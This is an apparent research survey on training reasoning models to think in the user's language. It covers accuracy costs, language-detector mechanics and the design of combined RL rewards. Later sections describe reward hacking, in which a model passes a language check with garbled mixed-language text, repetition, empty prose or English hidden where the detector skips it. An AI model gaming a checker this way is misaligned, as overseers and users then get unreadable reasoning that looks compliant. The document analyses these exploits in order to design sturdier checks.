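Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Logic-RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. Responses that contained certain Chinese words generally scored lower than responses without them, so the researchers argued that mixing languages harms reasoning and that rewards should penalise it.

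This comparison shows only a correlation, which isn't enough to establish that the Chinese words reduced accuracy. In the same analysis, responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than those without it, while responses containing "reevaluate" scored lower. A hyphen can't improve the reasoning, so the spelling must correlate with other differences between the responses. Likewise, the Chinese words may have appeared mostly when the model was already struggling.

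In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied when reasoning models mix languages, testing a wide range of models across 15 languages. They labelled the language of each line in a response and computed the entropy of the labels, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread across several. For a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its responses), entropy averaged 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Entropy was also higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects, and mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese.

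If models mix languages more on hard questions, mixed responses will score lower on average even if mixing does no harm. Li and colleagues saw QwQ switch entirely into another language when it got stuck, and often still fail. Comparing several responses to the same question is fairer. When they did this with saved copies of another model, Tina-Open-RS1, responses that switched language consistently did better than those that didn't. The difficulty of the question can't explain this difference, though the result doesn't prove that switching caused the success. GRPO also compares responses to the same question, so training on correct answers would encourage switching.

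Wang and colleagues also ran an intervention on translated knights-and-knaves puzzles. They restricted the reasoning to one writing system and left the final answer free. For Hindi questions, restricting the reasoning to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. Arabic and Japanese questions also benefited from Latin or Chinese characters, and for all three languages the native script gave the worst results. English, French and Chinese questions did best in their own script. (French and English share an alphabet, so the French result doesn't show that the models reasoned better in French than in English.)

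Allowing Latin and Chinese characters together was no better than allowing only one of them. The benefit in this experiment came from access to a language the model reasons well in.

The model's internal processing is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts activity in a model's intermediate layers into the token it would be most likely to output at that point. For Hindi questions, these tokens were mostly in the Latin alphabet until the last few layers, where Hindi script appeared. Requiring reasoning in Hindi may therefore conflict with how the model usually processes text.

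Most of these results would make sense if switching languages helps when it gives the model a stronger language or a more precise term, and hurts when it takes the model away from its stronger language. Confining QwQ to Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 but raised it on Chinese examination questions. The correlation in *Logic-RL* is too weak as evidence to count against this explanation, because it comes from one model on one type of puzzle, with no comparison between responses to the same question.

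Language variety may have a separate benefit during training. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built GRPO groups of five responses to each question, four in randomly chosen languages and one in the model's preferred language. The reward covered the answer and the format but not the language. Across four multilingual benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.6% after this training, against 54.2% after ordinary GRPO on the same multilingual questions with all responses in English. Llama3-8B averaged 38.5% with the mixed-language groups and 36.8% with ordinary GRPO.

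So English isn't always the best language to train in, even for accuracy. But Wu and colleagues let the model choose its language when they tested it, so their method doesn't guarantee that a Korean reader will get reasoning in Korean. A strict language check on every rollout would also remove most of the language variety their method depends on, unless the trainer changed the requested language along with the prompt.

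### The cost with and without practice

Accuracy falls most in models that had little or no training in reasoning in the requested language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on questions in 11 languages and found that they often didn't reason in the language requested. When a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was given AIME problems in French and told to think in French, about 97% of its traces were in English. When it was given Japanese problems and told to think in Japanese, about 80% were in Chinese.

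The researchers then wrote the first sentence of each trace in the requested language, stating that the model would think in that language. This worked far better than the instruction alone, but the models lost a lot of accuracy on difficult questions. The table covers the two largest models. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and MGSM is a set of 250 problems from GSM8K in several languages.

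| Model and test | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 32B, AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-distilled 32B, GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-distilled 32B, MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

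Requiring the input language barely lowers accuracy on the easy problems, and the distilled model improved slightly on them. On AIME, the same model lost a third of its correct answers. A figure for the accuracy lost to native-language reasoning is therefore hard to interpret unless the difficulty of the test is also given.

Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made it better at using the requested language, but its accuracy still fell.

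In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) came closer to the three-check reward. They translated the DeepScaleR mathematics problems into Chinese and trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on them with GRPO. A response earned 1 if its answer was correct and a language detector labelled it Chinese, and 0 otherwise. They needed this rule because without it the model reasoned in English even though the questions were in Chinese.

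The Chinese-trained model did consistently worse than one trained on the original English problems with the same settings. The published results show this gap only in a graph. The reasoning language may not be the only cause, because the language of the training questions changed too, and GPT-4.1-nano, the small model that translated the problems, may have made errors in some of them.

Dobler and colleagues avoided that difficulty by training on the same questions with two different rewards. One gave extra credit for reasoning in English, and the other for reasoning in the language of the question. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages, for 500 steps per run. The training problems came from a generator that made each task harder as the model improved, so a model that was weak in Swahili could start with problems it could solve.

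Both rewards kept most responses in the required language. In languages the models had trained in, 90.7% of responses were in English under the English reward, and 94.9% were in the training language under the native one. English reasoning gave better results by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

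A few failed runs strengthen the case that the reasoning language caused the difference. For some training languages, two of the models kept reasoning in the language of the question despite the English reward, and their scores stayed close to those of models trained with the native reward. If some other feature of the English reward had caused the difference, it should have helped these models too.

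Some losses are also much larger than the averages. On easy mathematics problems in several languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili, Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored more than ten points higher when it reasoned in English rather than in the language of the problem. When it was trained on all 11 languages together, the advantage of English was still 6.6 points.

The comparison also leaves out the hardest cases. Dobler and colleagues used the native reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were already in the target language, because a model can't be rewarded for something it never does. For SmolLM3-3B and most of the Qwen3 models that had already had further training, only Chinese qualified. The range of 1.3 to 4.1 points therefore covers only languages that a model already used some of the time, and the accuracy loss in other languages could be much larger.

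| Experiment | How the model was kept in the language | Test | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Opening sentence, no training | AIME, R1-distilled 32B, average of 11 languages | 8.5 |
| Li and colleagues, QwQ | English words blocked, no training | MATH-500 in Chinese | 5.6 |
| Park and colleagues | Reward for the share of Ukrainian words | GSM8K in Ukrainian | 8.4 |
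| Dobler and colleagues | Native instead of English reward, 500 steps | Average of several benchmarks | 1.3 to 4.1 |

Dobler and colleagues suggest that sustained training explains why their gap between native and English reasoning is smaller than the one Qi and colleagues found. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in their models, languages and tests. Llama-3.2-3B had a full GRPO run in Ukrainian and still ended 8.4 points behind the version that switched to English. A clean test would measure the gap at several points during training, using one model and one set of problems.

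### Is readable working worth the loss?

Qi and colleagues argue that the language of a reasoning trace matters as much as the accuracy of the answer, because users can oversee the reasoning only if they can read it. A student who asks in Thai for help with algebra needs steps they can read, so a correct answer after a page of English is little use. Anyone deciding whether to trust an answer also needs to be able to read the reasoning.

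The main alternative is to let the model reason in English and reply in the user's language. Models already tend to do this. Wang and colleagues found that even when the reasoning mixed several languages, the final answer was usually in the language of the question. Park and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model reasons freely but must give a short plan or explanation in the user's language. A separate program could also translate the whole reasoning trace.

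Translating a model's English reasoning keeps the accuracy of reasoning in English, but the reader then has to check a translation. A translator might smooth over a faulty step or introduce a new mistake, and a summary can leave out the line where the reasoning went wrong. If the model reasons in the input language, the reader can check the original reasoning directly.

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly when it reasons in English and 72 when it reasons in the user's language. Reasoning in the user's language produces three more mistakes, so it leaves fewer undetected only if readers who follow the working catch at least four more than they would have caught from the English version or a translation. Even then, readers who catch a mistake still don't have the right answer.

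For French or Chinese, with a model that has had plenty of training in the language, the loss of accuracy seems acceptable whenever someone will read the working. It is harder to justify on AIME problems with the R1-distilled model that Qi and colleagues tested, which made 8.5 more mistakes per 100 questions when it reasoned in the requested language. Given that loss, and since few readers can check competition mathematics in any language, English reasoning with a translated explanation looks like the better choice for these problems until the model improves.

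The choice is hardest for speakers of languages such as Swahili and Telugu. They could lose the most accuracy when the model reasons in their language, but those who don't read English would also benefit most from reasoning they can follow. Other people may also read the reasoning, such as a developer who audits thousands of traces and might find English easier to check than Telugu.

The experiments measured accuracy and language, but not how many mistakes readers caught. A trial that gave people the same flawed solutions in their own language, in English and in translation would show how much accuracy is worth giving up for readable reasoning.

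## How does a program tell which language a response is in, and can a model fool it?

A reward for reasoning in the reader's language depends on a language detector to label each response. Detectors are reliable on a page of ordinary prose in a widely used language. Reasoning traces are harder to label because they contain formulas, very short lines and sometimes two languages. Many trainers use a single label for the whole trace, so a trace can contain a lot of English and still pass as Thai or French. One research team reports that this happened in training. But no controlled experiment seems to have shown a model learning to fool the detector when it is rewarded only if format, answer and language all pass.

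### How detectors work

Most detectors count character n-grams, which are short runs of letters, rather than looking words up in a dictionary. For example, the run "ção" points to Portuguese and "ción" to Spanish. *Think Natively*, *R3S*, Fan and colleagues, and Dobler and colleagues all use langdetect, a Python version of a library that Nakatani released in 2010. Langdetect stores how often runs of one to three characters occur in each of 55 languages. It combines the evidence from different runs by multiplying their probabilities, as if the runs were independent.

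Suppose a text yields 100 n-grams. Sixty are twice as common in French as in English, and the other 40 are twice as common in English. The odds in favor of French are 2⁶⁰ / 2⁴⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million to one. The detector therefore gives French a probability close to 1, although 40% of the n-grams favored English. This probability measures how much better French fits than the other languages, assuming that the whole text is in one language, and not how much of the text is in French.

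Other detectors differ in their details:

| Method | How it picks a language | A weak point in reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| langdetect | Frequencies of character runs, drawn from the text at random | The label can change from one run to the next |
| langid | Frequencies of byte runs chosen because they separate languages well | It always picks one of its candidate languages, even if none is right |
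| fastText | A classifier that averages learned values for words and character runs | It gives mixed text a single top label |
| Script share | The proportion of characters from one writing system | It can't separate languages that share a script |

Short texts are hard for any of these methods to classify. If a response ends with only a boxed 9, there are no letters to classify, and langdetect returns an error instead of a language. The programmer has to decide how to score that error. Counting it as a failure would reject every correct response that ends with a bare number.

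Closely related languages share many n-grams, so a detector can label a short line of Spanish as Portuguese. It may also not support low-resource languages. Yoruba and Icelandic, for example, are not among langdetect's 55 languages, so a reward that depends on its label would give 0 to every response in either language.

Formulas and code add Latin letters to a text in any language. LaTeX commands such as `\frac` and `\begin` come from English words, as do most programming keywords. A short Korean explanation with a lot of LaTeX may therefore look less Korean to a language detector than it is.

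To cope with stray names and symbols, langdetect deletes the unaccented Latin letters from a text if there are fewer than half as many of them as letters from other scripts. This makes sense for a Thai news article that mentions a foreign company, but it also means that almost a third of the letters in a Thai trace can be English without affecting the label.

For each text, langdetect draws random n-grams until one language is nearly certain, repeats this seven times and averages the results. Clear text gets the same label every time, but short or mixed text may not, so the same response could earn 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. Fixing the random seed makes the label repeatable, but not more accurate.

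### How accurate are they on reasoning traces?

Nakatani's documentation reports over 99% precision for the original library on 53 languages. That figure long predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how well the library handles lines of half-finished algebra. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test. They followed models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family through several stages of training, measured whether the models solved competition problems in the requested language, and checked their language detector against a second judge.

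Their check works as follows:

1. It takes the visible reasoning trace and removes the mathematical expressions.
2. It splits the remaining text into pieces of roughly a sentence each.
3. If there are more than 60 pieces, it picks 60 that are evenly spaced, so that the sample covers both the beginning and the end.
4. It labels each piece with langid, which may choose only from the six languages in the main study: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.
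5. It passes the trace if at least half of the pieces are in the requested language.

A language model then estimated how much of each of 609 non-English traces was in the requested language, without knowing langid's results. Its estimates had a 97.9% correlation with langid's and differed from them by 5.7 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that the check can tell a mostly English trace from a mostly Spanish one, but weaker evidence about mixed traces. Before training, the smaller Qwen3 model reasoned in English on almost every Spanish, French and Arabic problem, and after training on translated solutions it almost always used the requested language. If most of the 609 traces were close to 0% or 100%, two methods could correlate very strongly and still disagree about the few traces near 50%, where the pass mark lies.

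The list of candidate languages also affects accuracy. With only six on the list, langid can't mislabel Spanish as Portuguese or Catalan, which helps on short sentences, but it would have to give a Swedish sentence one of the six labels. Li and colleagues had to extend the list to eleven when they tested five more languages, including Swedish and Swahili.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the error rate for single sentences. They gave a model English problems and told it to reason in English. All 120 traces passed as English, but on average langid labelled only 91.3% of the pieces as English. Some of the other 8.7% may have contained another language, but most were probably fragments such as "Case 2", which are hard to classify once the formulas are removed.

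### Where to set the pass mark

Requiring a perfect score is unrealistic because language identifiers sometimes mislabel single sentences. Suppose langid mislabels 8.7% of the sentences in a trace that is entirely in the right language, and the errors are independent. The table shows how a 60-sentence trace would fare under different pass marks.

| Sentences that must have the right label | Wrong labels allowed | Chance that the trace passes |
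|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 6 | 74% |
| 95% | 3 | 22% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.4% |

A pass mark of 50% almost never rejects a good trace, but it accepts traces in which half the sentences are English. The share of English words can be even higher, because a short sentence counts as much as a long one. A trace with 30 four-word Spanish sentences and 30 twenty-word English sentences passes as Spanish, although only 120 of its 720 words (17%) are Spanish. Weighting each sentence by its length would prevent this.

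Li and colleagues used the 50% rule only to evaluate models. Their training reward used a sliding score for language, so a half-English trace would have received a lower reward than one entirely in Spanish. If the 50% rule were a condition in a conjunctive reward, both traces would receive the full reward.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, raised the language requirement during training. They first taught a model to write some of its reasoning steps in the target language and the rest in English. They then used reinforcement learning with a small bonus for correct answers in which enough lines were in the target language. The threshold started at 10% of lines. Every 40 training steps, it rose by 10 percentage points if at least 90% of the correct, well-formed responses already met it, up to a limit of 95%.

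Their check removes formulas with a regular expression and labels each remaining line with langdetect:

language score = lines in the target language / lines that contain any natural language

The score excludes lines that contain only mathematics, so a trace with 18 lines in Korean, two in English and ten of pure algebra scores 18/20, or 90%, instead of 18/30.

By the end of training, the smaller of the two models wrote between 96.9% and 98.1% of its lines in the target language on MMATH, a set of competition problems in several languages. So a high pass mark can work, at least when the model reaches it gradually. The model may have improved partly by learning to write lines that langdetect labels easily. That would be harmless if the lines were also clear to a reader.

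### Which text to check, and against what

The projects also differ in how much of the response they check.

| Source | Text checked | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Trace and answer | Both in the language of the question |
| *Think Natively* | Trace and answer | Exactly one language detected in each, and the right one |
| Wang and colleagues | Each line of the reasoning | A rising share of lines, from 10% to 95% |
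| Li and colleagues | Up to 60 sentences of the trace | At least half |

Checking the trace and the answer separately prevents a long Korean trace from hiding a short English explanation at the end. But the answer is often short, and detectors are least reliable on short text. Checking only the answer would not detect English reasoning, because models tend to reply in the user's language even when they have reasoned in English.

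The rule in *Think Natively* requires that only one language be detected, but a mixed text can still pass. When langdetect lists several languages, they are competing guesses about the whole text. A mixed text can produce a single guess that is almost certain, as in the French example above.

Some language checks examine only the response. In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer financial questions and subtracted 0.5 from its reward if neither Chinese nor English made up at least 80% of the response's tokens. This discourages mixing languages, but a response entirely in English to a Chinese question gets no penalty. Preventing this requires comparing the response's language with the question's.

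### Why Spanish needs a different test from Russian

Counting characters is a simple alternative to a language detector. If a trace should be in Russian, the program can remove the formulas and calculate what share of the remaining letters are Cyrillic. This takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same text. It can't distinguish Russian from Ukrainian, but that hardly matters if English is the only other language likely to appear.

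Checking which script a trace uses cannot distinguish Spanish or French from English, because a trace in any of the three would be close to 100% Latin script.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a language model translate English solutions into five languages for their training data. They needed to reject translations with too much English left in them. For Chinese, Arabic and Russian, they required more than half of the characters in the prose to be in the right script. For Spanish and French, they counted English function words, such as "the" and "of", and required their share to be below 15%. It is hard to write an English sentence on any subject without these words.

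Both tests let some English through. If function words make up 40% of ordinary English prose, a trace that is one-third English scores about 13% and passes. The word list also has to account for words that exist in both languages, such as "on", which is an English preposition and a very common French pronoun.

A language model then judged 250 of the accepted traces in each language, which gives a direct measure of what the filter missed.

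| Language | Test | Accepted traces with moderate or severe English residue |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Script share | 4.0% |
| Russian | Script share | 5.6% |
| Arabic | Script share | 16.0% |
| Spanish | English function words | 6.0% |
| French | English function words | 4.4% |

These false positives come from a data filter, where no model was training against the test, so they show how often ordinary translation errors get past it. A model in training could get more errors past the test, because it produces many variations and the reward reinforces any that pass.

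### A reported case of a model fooling the detector

Wang and colleagues come closest to showing that a model can fool the language check. They reproduced M-Thinker, the training method from *Think Natively*, which applies langdetect to the whole trace. One resulting trace was a jumble of formulas, broken Thai, English phrases and a few Chinese characters, yet passed the check as Thai. They describe this as reward hacking.

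Langdetect's deletion of Latin letters could explain why the English phrases went undetected, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. It can't explain their French results, which were worse. The table shows MMATH scores for three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Correct answers | Lines in French | Correct, with at least 90% of lines in French |
|---|---|---|---|
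| M-Thinker | 36.5% | 80.4% | 10.1% |
| Small bonus if the whole response is labelled French | 29.3% | 90.4% | 14.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, scored line by line | 36.0% | 98.1% | 35.1% |

M-Thinker and the line-by-line method solved almost the same number of problems, but most of M-Thinker's correct solutions contained too many lines that langdetect did not label as French. In *R3S*, M-Thinker versions of three other models averaged at least 99.7% for language consistency over the same five languages. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and training data were different. *R3S* also didn't score individual lines, and a check on the whole trace could miss this kind of mixing.

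The evidence is limited because the methods differ in much more than the detector. M-Thinker's reward includes a score from a language model that compares the trace with an English solution, and this comparison might itself encourage English phrases. Some of the failed lines may have been French but too short to classify. Wang and colleagues' model also had an advantage because it was trained on almost the same measure used in the comparison. The problem was far less severe with a larger model of 8 billion parameters. M-Thinker's share of correct and consistently French solutions rose to 33.2%, against 41.2% for the line-by-line method.

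M-Thinker's reward is nearly conjunctive. A response gets −1 if it fails the format or language check. If it passes both, it gets 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 2 for a correct one, depending on how it compares with the English solution. A response must therefore pass all three checks to earn a positive reward, as in Fan and colleagues' design. Unlike a strict pass-or-fail reward, however, M-Thinker's reward is higher for a wrong answer in Thai than for a wrong answer in English.

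### Other ways to pass without readable reasoning

Mixed or broken text is only one way to get the right label. The others have less evidence behind them.

| Way to pass the language check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mixed or broken text that gets the right label | Reported in training, though the cause is an inference |
| Repeating the question or filling space | Seen in related training, but not shown to be a way of fooling the check |
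| Fluent text that does no useful work | A related pattern seen under a different reward |
| A few words of prose around formulas | Possible, not yet shown |
| English in a part of the response that the check skips | Possible, not yet shown |

**Repetition.** A language detector doesn't check whether a sentence has already appeared. Li and colleagues show an Arabic trace that passes the language check even though it restates part of the question 442 times and reaches the length limit without giving an answer. The model had been trained on translated solutions but not yet with reinforcement learning, so it can't have been exploiting a reward. Under a conjunctive reward, this trace would score 0 because it has no answer.

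A French trace from the same model is more worrying because, with the right format, it would earn the full reward. It repeats one passage 25 times, continues for 12,568 tokens and then gives the correct answer in French. Li and colleagues detected the repetition with a compression test. Repetitive text compresses well, and they count a trace as looping if compression shrinks it by more than 85%.

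*R3S* found that models trained with a language reward often repeated themselves. On AIME problems, 30.7% of responses were repetitive after training with a small language bonus and 44.4% after M-Thinker training, compared with 4.2% for the original model, which reasoned in English. Both trained models were almost perfectly consistent in language.

However, the language reward may not be the cause of the repetition. On the easier MATH-500 problems, a model trained only to imitate solutions in the target languages repeated itself in 21.5% of responses, more than either of the models trained with a language reward. A model that reasons poorly in the target language could fall into loops even if it had no incentive to fool the detector. The reward used for *R3S* includes a repetition check that fails a response if any run of 20 tokens appears twice or a long line appears six times, but the final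 *R3S* model still repeated itself in 9.8% of responses to the AIME problems.

**Fluent but empty text.** A model could write a page of grammatical Korean about the importance of working carefully, then box the right answer, and any language detector would pass it. The closest observed case comes from Li and colleagues, who trained with a separate reward for language. Responses with wrong answers still received much of the reward when they were written almost perfectly in the target language, though they weren't necessarily empty. Under a conjunctive reward, the model would also have to get the answer right, either by working it out in a few visible lines or by reasoning that it doesn't write down.

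Removing the mathematics before checking the language keeps solutions written in the right language from being misclassified, but it also makes the score depend more on the words that remain. Under the line-by-line formula, a trace with one Korean sentence and 50 lines of algebra scores 1/1, or 100%. Such a trace may be readable for a routine calculation, but in a proof or a counting problem the reader would need an explanation of why each step follows. Requiring a minimum amount of prose would prevent the extreme case, though it might also encourage padding.

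**English outside the checked text.** A check that covers only the trace misses an English explanation in the answer. A check that removes everything between dollar signs would also remove an English sentence written inside a formula with LaTeX's `\text` command. By default, langdetect processes only the first 10,000 characters of a text. A French trace of 8,000 tokens can easily be twice that long, so if the trainer passes it in one piece, the second half could be in English without affecting the label. Li and colleagues avoid this last problem by splitting the trace into sentences and sampling from all of it.

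### What a strict reward would encourage

When a response must pass every check to earn the reward, a model has much less incentive to use some of these tricks than others. Repetition and empty text don't help it find the answer, and they take up space it could use for reasoning. Mixing in English can help it find the answer, because many models reason better in English.

Suppose a model writes eight well-formed responses to a Thai question. Four are entirely in Thai, and one of them is correct. The other four are partly in English, and three of them are correct. If the detector labels all eight as Thai, the mixed responses' advantages add up to +2 and the Thai responses' to −2. Training then favors mixing languages, just as a reward based only on correctness favors English, so the model can learn to exploit the detector without planning to.

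A detector that caught the mixing would reverse the result. Only the one correct response in Thai would earn 1, and the mixed responses' advantages would add up to about −1.51. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with the same conjunctive reward, except that the language check would give the whole trace a single label for one copy and score each sentence for the other. They could then ask native speakers which traces they can follow.

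## Should the three results be multiplied, added or gated?

The program must combine the results of the three checks into one number. If each result is 1 or 0, multiplying them gives the conjunctive reward, because a single zero makes the product zero. An additive reward is a weighted sum, so a response that passes only some checks still gets part of the reward. A gated reward gives credit for one property only if the response also has another. For example, it may give credit for language only when the answer is correct.

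Multiplying, adding and gating all give full reward to a response that passes every check, but they differ in how they reward responses that pass only some checks, which can be most responses early in training.

### Four rules applied to four responses

The Korean question about the divisors of 196 shows the differences. Response A passes every check, B reasons in English, C has the wrong answer, and D leaves out the box. The additive and gated formulas come from *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, in which Li and colleagues trained a model with each in turn:

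additive reward = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × language

gated reward = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × language)

Correctness is 1 or 0. Language is a sliding score from 0 to 1, assumed here to be 0 for B and 1 for the others. Neither formula has a term for format, but a program that looks for a box can't find D's answer, so D counts as wrong. The fourth rule, from *R3S*, gives 1 if the response passes every check, 0.1 if only the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. It also includes a repetition check, which all four responses are assumed to pass.

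The table gives each response's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Response | Conjunctive | Additive | Gated | *R3S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes everything | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.44) | 1 (+1.31) | 1 (+1.72) |
| B: reasons in English | 0 (−0.58) | 0.7 (+0.42) | 0.7 (+0.63) | 0 (−0.65) |
| C: wrong answer | 0 (−0.58) | 0.3 (−0.93) | 0 (−0.97) | 0.1 (−0.42) |
| D: no box | 0 (−0.58) | 0.3 (−0.93) | 0 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.65) |

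All four rules make A more likely, but the additive and gated rules also make B more likely. B's reward is 0.7 under both of these rules, but its advantage is larger under the gated rule. That rule gives C and D no credit for language, which lowers the group's average and leaves B further above it.

Now suppose the model had written only B, C and D. These are the advantages:

| Response | Conjunctive | Additive | Gated | *R3S* |
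|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: reasons in English | 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| C: wrong answer | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| D: no box | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The conjunctive rule gives no update. The additive and gated rules push the model towards English, because only the English response earns credit for correctness. The rule in *R3S* pushes the model towards Korean by reinforcing a wrong answer.

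The training procedure in *R3S* discards or retries groups that contain no correct answer, but the published algorithm checks only correctness at this step, so B's English solution would keep the group in. The model would then learn to write in Korean before it could solve the problem in Korean. That may be useful at the start of training, and the final models did reason in the requested language at least 99.9% of the time.

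In a group where every answer is wrong, the additive rule rewards only language. If two of four wrong answers are in Korean and two are in English, the Korean answers each get a reward of 0.3 and an advantage of +1, while the English answers each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. The conjunctive and gated rules give all four responses 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

When the responses in a group differ only in partial credit, the size of that credit doesn't matter. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a reward of 0.1 against 0 produces the same advantages as 1 against 0. Dobler and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, so a small credit keeps its small effect.

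### Rewards in other systems

The French company Mistral combines a gate with a sum. *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model, describes a strict format check that comes before everything else. The response must begin with an opening thinking tag, contain exactly one pair of tags, and put a mathematical answer in a box after the reasoning. A response that fails gets 0, and the program doesn't grade it further. The other scores are:

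- 0.1 for passing the format check
- 0.9 more for a correct answer
- 0.1 more if a classifier gives the question, the reasoning and the answer the same language label
- a deduction of up to 0.1 as the response approaches the length limit

As *Magistral* describes it, the language bonus doesn't depend on a correct answer. Response A earns 1.1, B earns 1.0, C earns 0.2 and D earns 0. Reasoning in English therefore lowers a correct response's reward by only about 9%.

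The deduction for length can cancel the language bonus entirely, and text in some languages reaches the limit sooner than in others. Li and colleagues found that the same text takes 1.31 times as many tokens in Russian as in English with the Qwen3 tokenizer. If Mistral's tokenizer behaves similarly, a long solution in Russian could lose its bonus even though the same solution in English would have stayed under the limit. *Magistral* doesn't report that this happened.

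In the reward that Dobler and colleagues gated on correctness, a correct answer earns 1, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for the right language. A earns 2.0, B earns 1.5 and C earns nothing. D also earns nothing if the program can't extract its answer.

*CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that adds weighted scores for correctness, language and format. GPT-4.1 judges correctness and language, so only the format score is strictly a verifiable reward. The judge can recognise a correct answer outside the required tags, so a response like D would lose only 5% of its reward.

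Their instructions also conflict with the language score. The model is told to reason mainly in English and give the final answer in the patient's language, but the judge is told to check whether the response is entirely in the language of the question. A model that follows its instructions therefore loses the language credit if the judge reads the reasoning. If the judge reads only the answer, the credit doesn't measure the language of the reasoning.

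The next table puts these rewards on one scale, as a percentage of what A earns.

| Reward | A | B: English reasoning | C: wrong answer | D: badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *R3S* | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, gated | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 100 | 91 | 18 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, additive | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
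| Onyame and colleagues | 100 | 70 | 35 | 95 |

The reward in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) doesn't fit in the table because it has no separate score for a correct final answer. It is the sum of three parts. Two measure how closely the meaning of the reasoning matches an English reference solution, one as a whole and the other sentence by sentence. The third is 1 if a detector finds the right language and 0 otherwise. A response could follow the reference closely, make an arithmetic error in the last line and still earn nearly the full reward.

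Training with that system raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the English GSM8K problems from 81.2% to 87.3%, but the share of MGSM problems it solved correctly and in the right language stayed at 58.1%. The combined training did preserve the model's use of other languages. The fully trained model used the right language on 97.8% of the MGSM problems, compared with 31.0% for a copy trained only to imitate English solutions.

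### How large does the language credit have to be?

The weights determine how much more accurate English responses must be than Korean ones before training favors English. In a group of only Korean and English responses, the push towards English is proportional to the difference between the two languages' average rewards. Those averages are easy to calculate if all the responses are well formed and the language detector makes no mistakes.

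Under the additive rule, English responses earn 0.7 times their accuracy on average, while Korean responses earn 0.7 times their accuracy plus 0.3. Training favors English only if it is more accurate than Korean by more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percentage points. Under the gated rule, English responses earn the same average reward, but Korean responses earn an average reward equal to their accuracy. Training then favors English if Korean accuracy is less than 70% of English accuracy.

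The table shows how accurate the model has to be in Korean for training to favor Korean.

| Reward | If English accuracy is 60% | If English accuracy is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | above 60% | above 20% |
| *Magistral* | above 49% | above 9% |
| Dobler and colleagues | above 45% | above 15% |
| Li and colleagues, gated | above 42% | above 14% |
| Li and colleagues, additive | above 17% | any accuracy |
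| Conjunctive | above 0% | above 0% |

A gated bonus has the least effect on hard problems, where few responses earn it and where models also tend to gain most from using English. An additive bonus keeps its value on these problems, so it does more to keep responses in Korean. The conjunctive reward never favors English, but it gives no training signal when no Korean response is correct.

*R3S* tests a small additive bonus through one of its comparison methods, SoftLC-RL, which follows *Magistral* in adding 0.1 for the right language to a reward for correct answers. Another comparison method is M-Thinker, the nearly conjunctive method from *Think Natively*. The scores below are the share of MMATH responses that were both correct and in the right language, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

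| Model | Small language bonus | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 24.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 55.9% |

On the two Qwen3 models, the choice made almost no difference. On the smallest model, most of the gap came from Korean. The model trained with the small bonus answered 38.9% of the Korean problems correctly but none in Korean, while M-Thinker scored 23.6% on the joint measure. In the other four languages, the two models averaged 30.2% and 31.3%, respectively.

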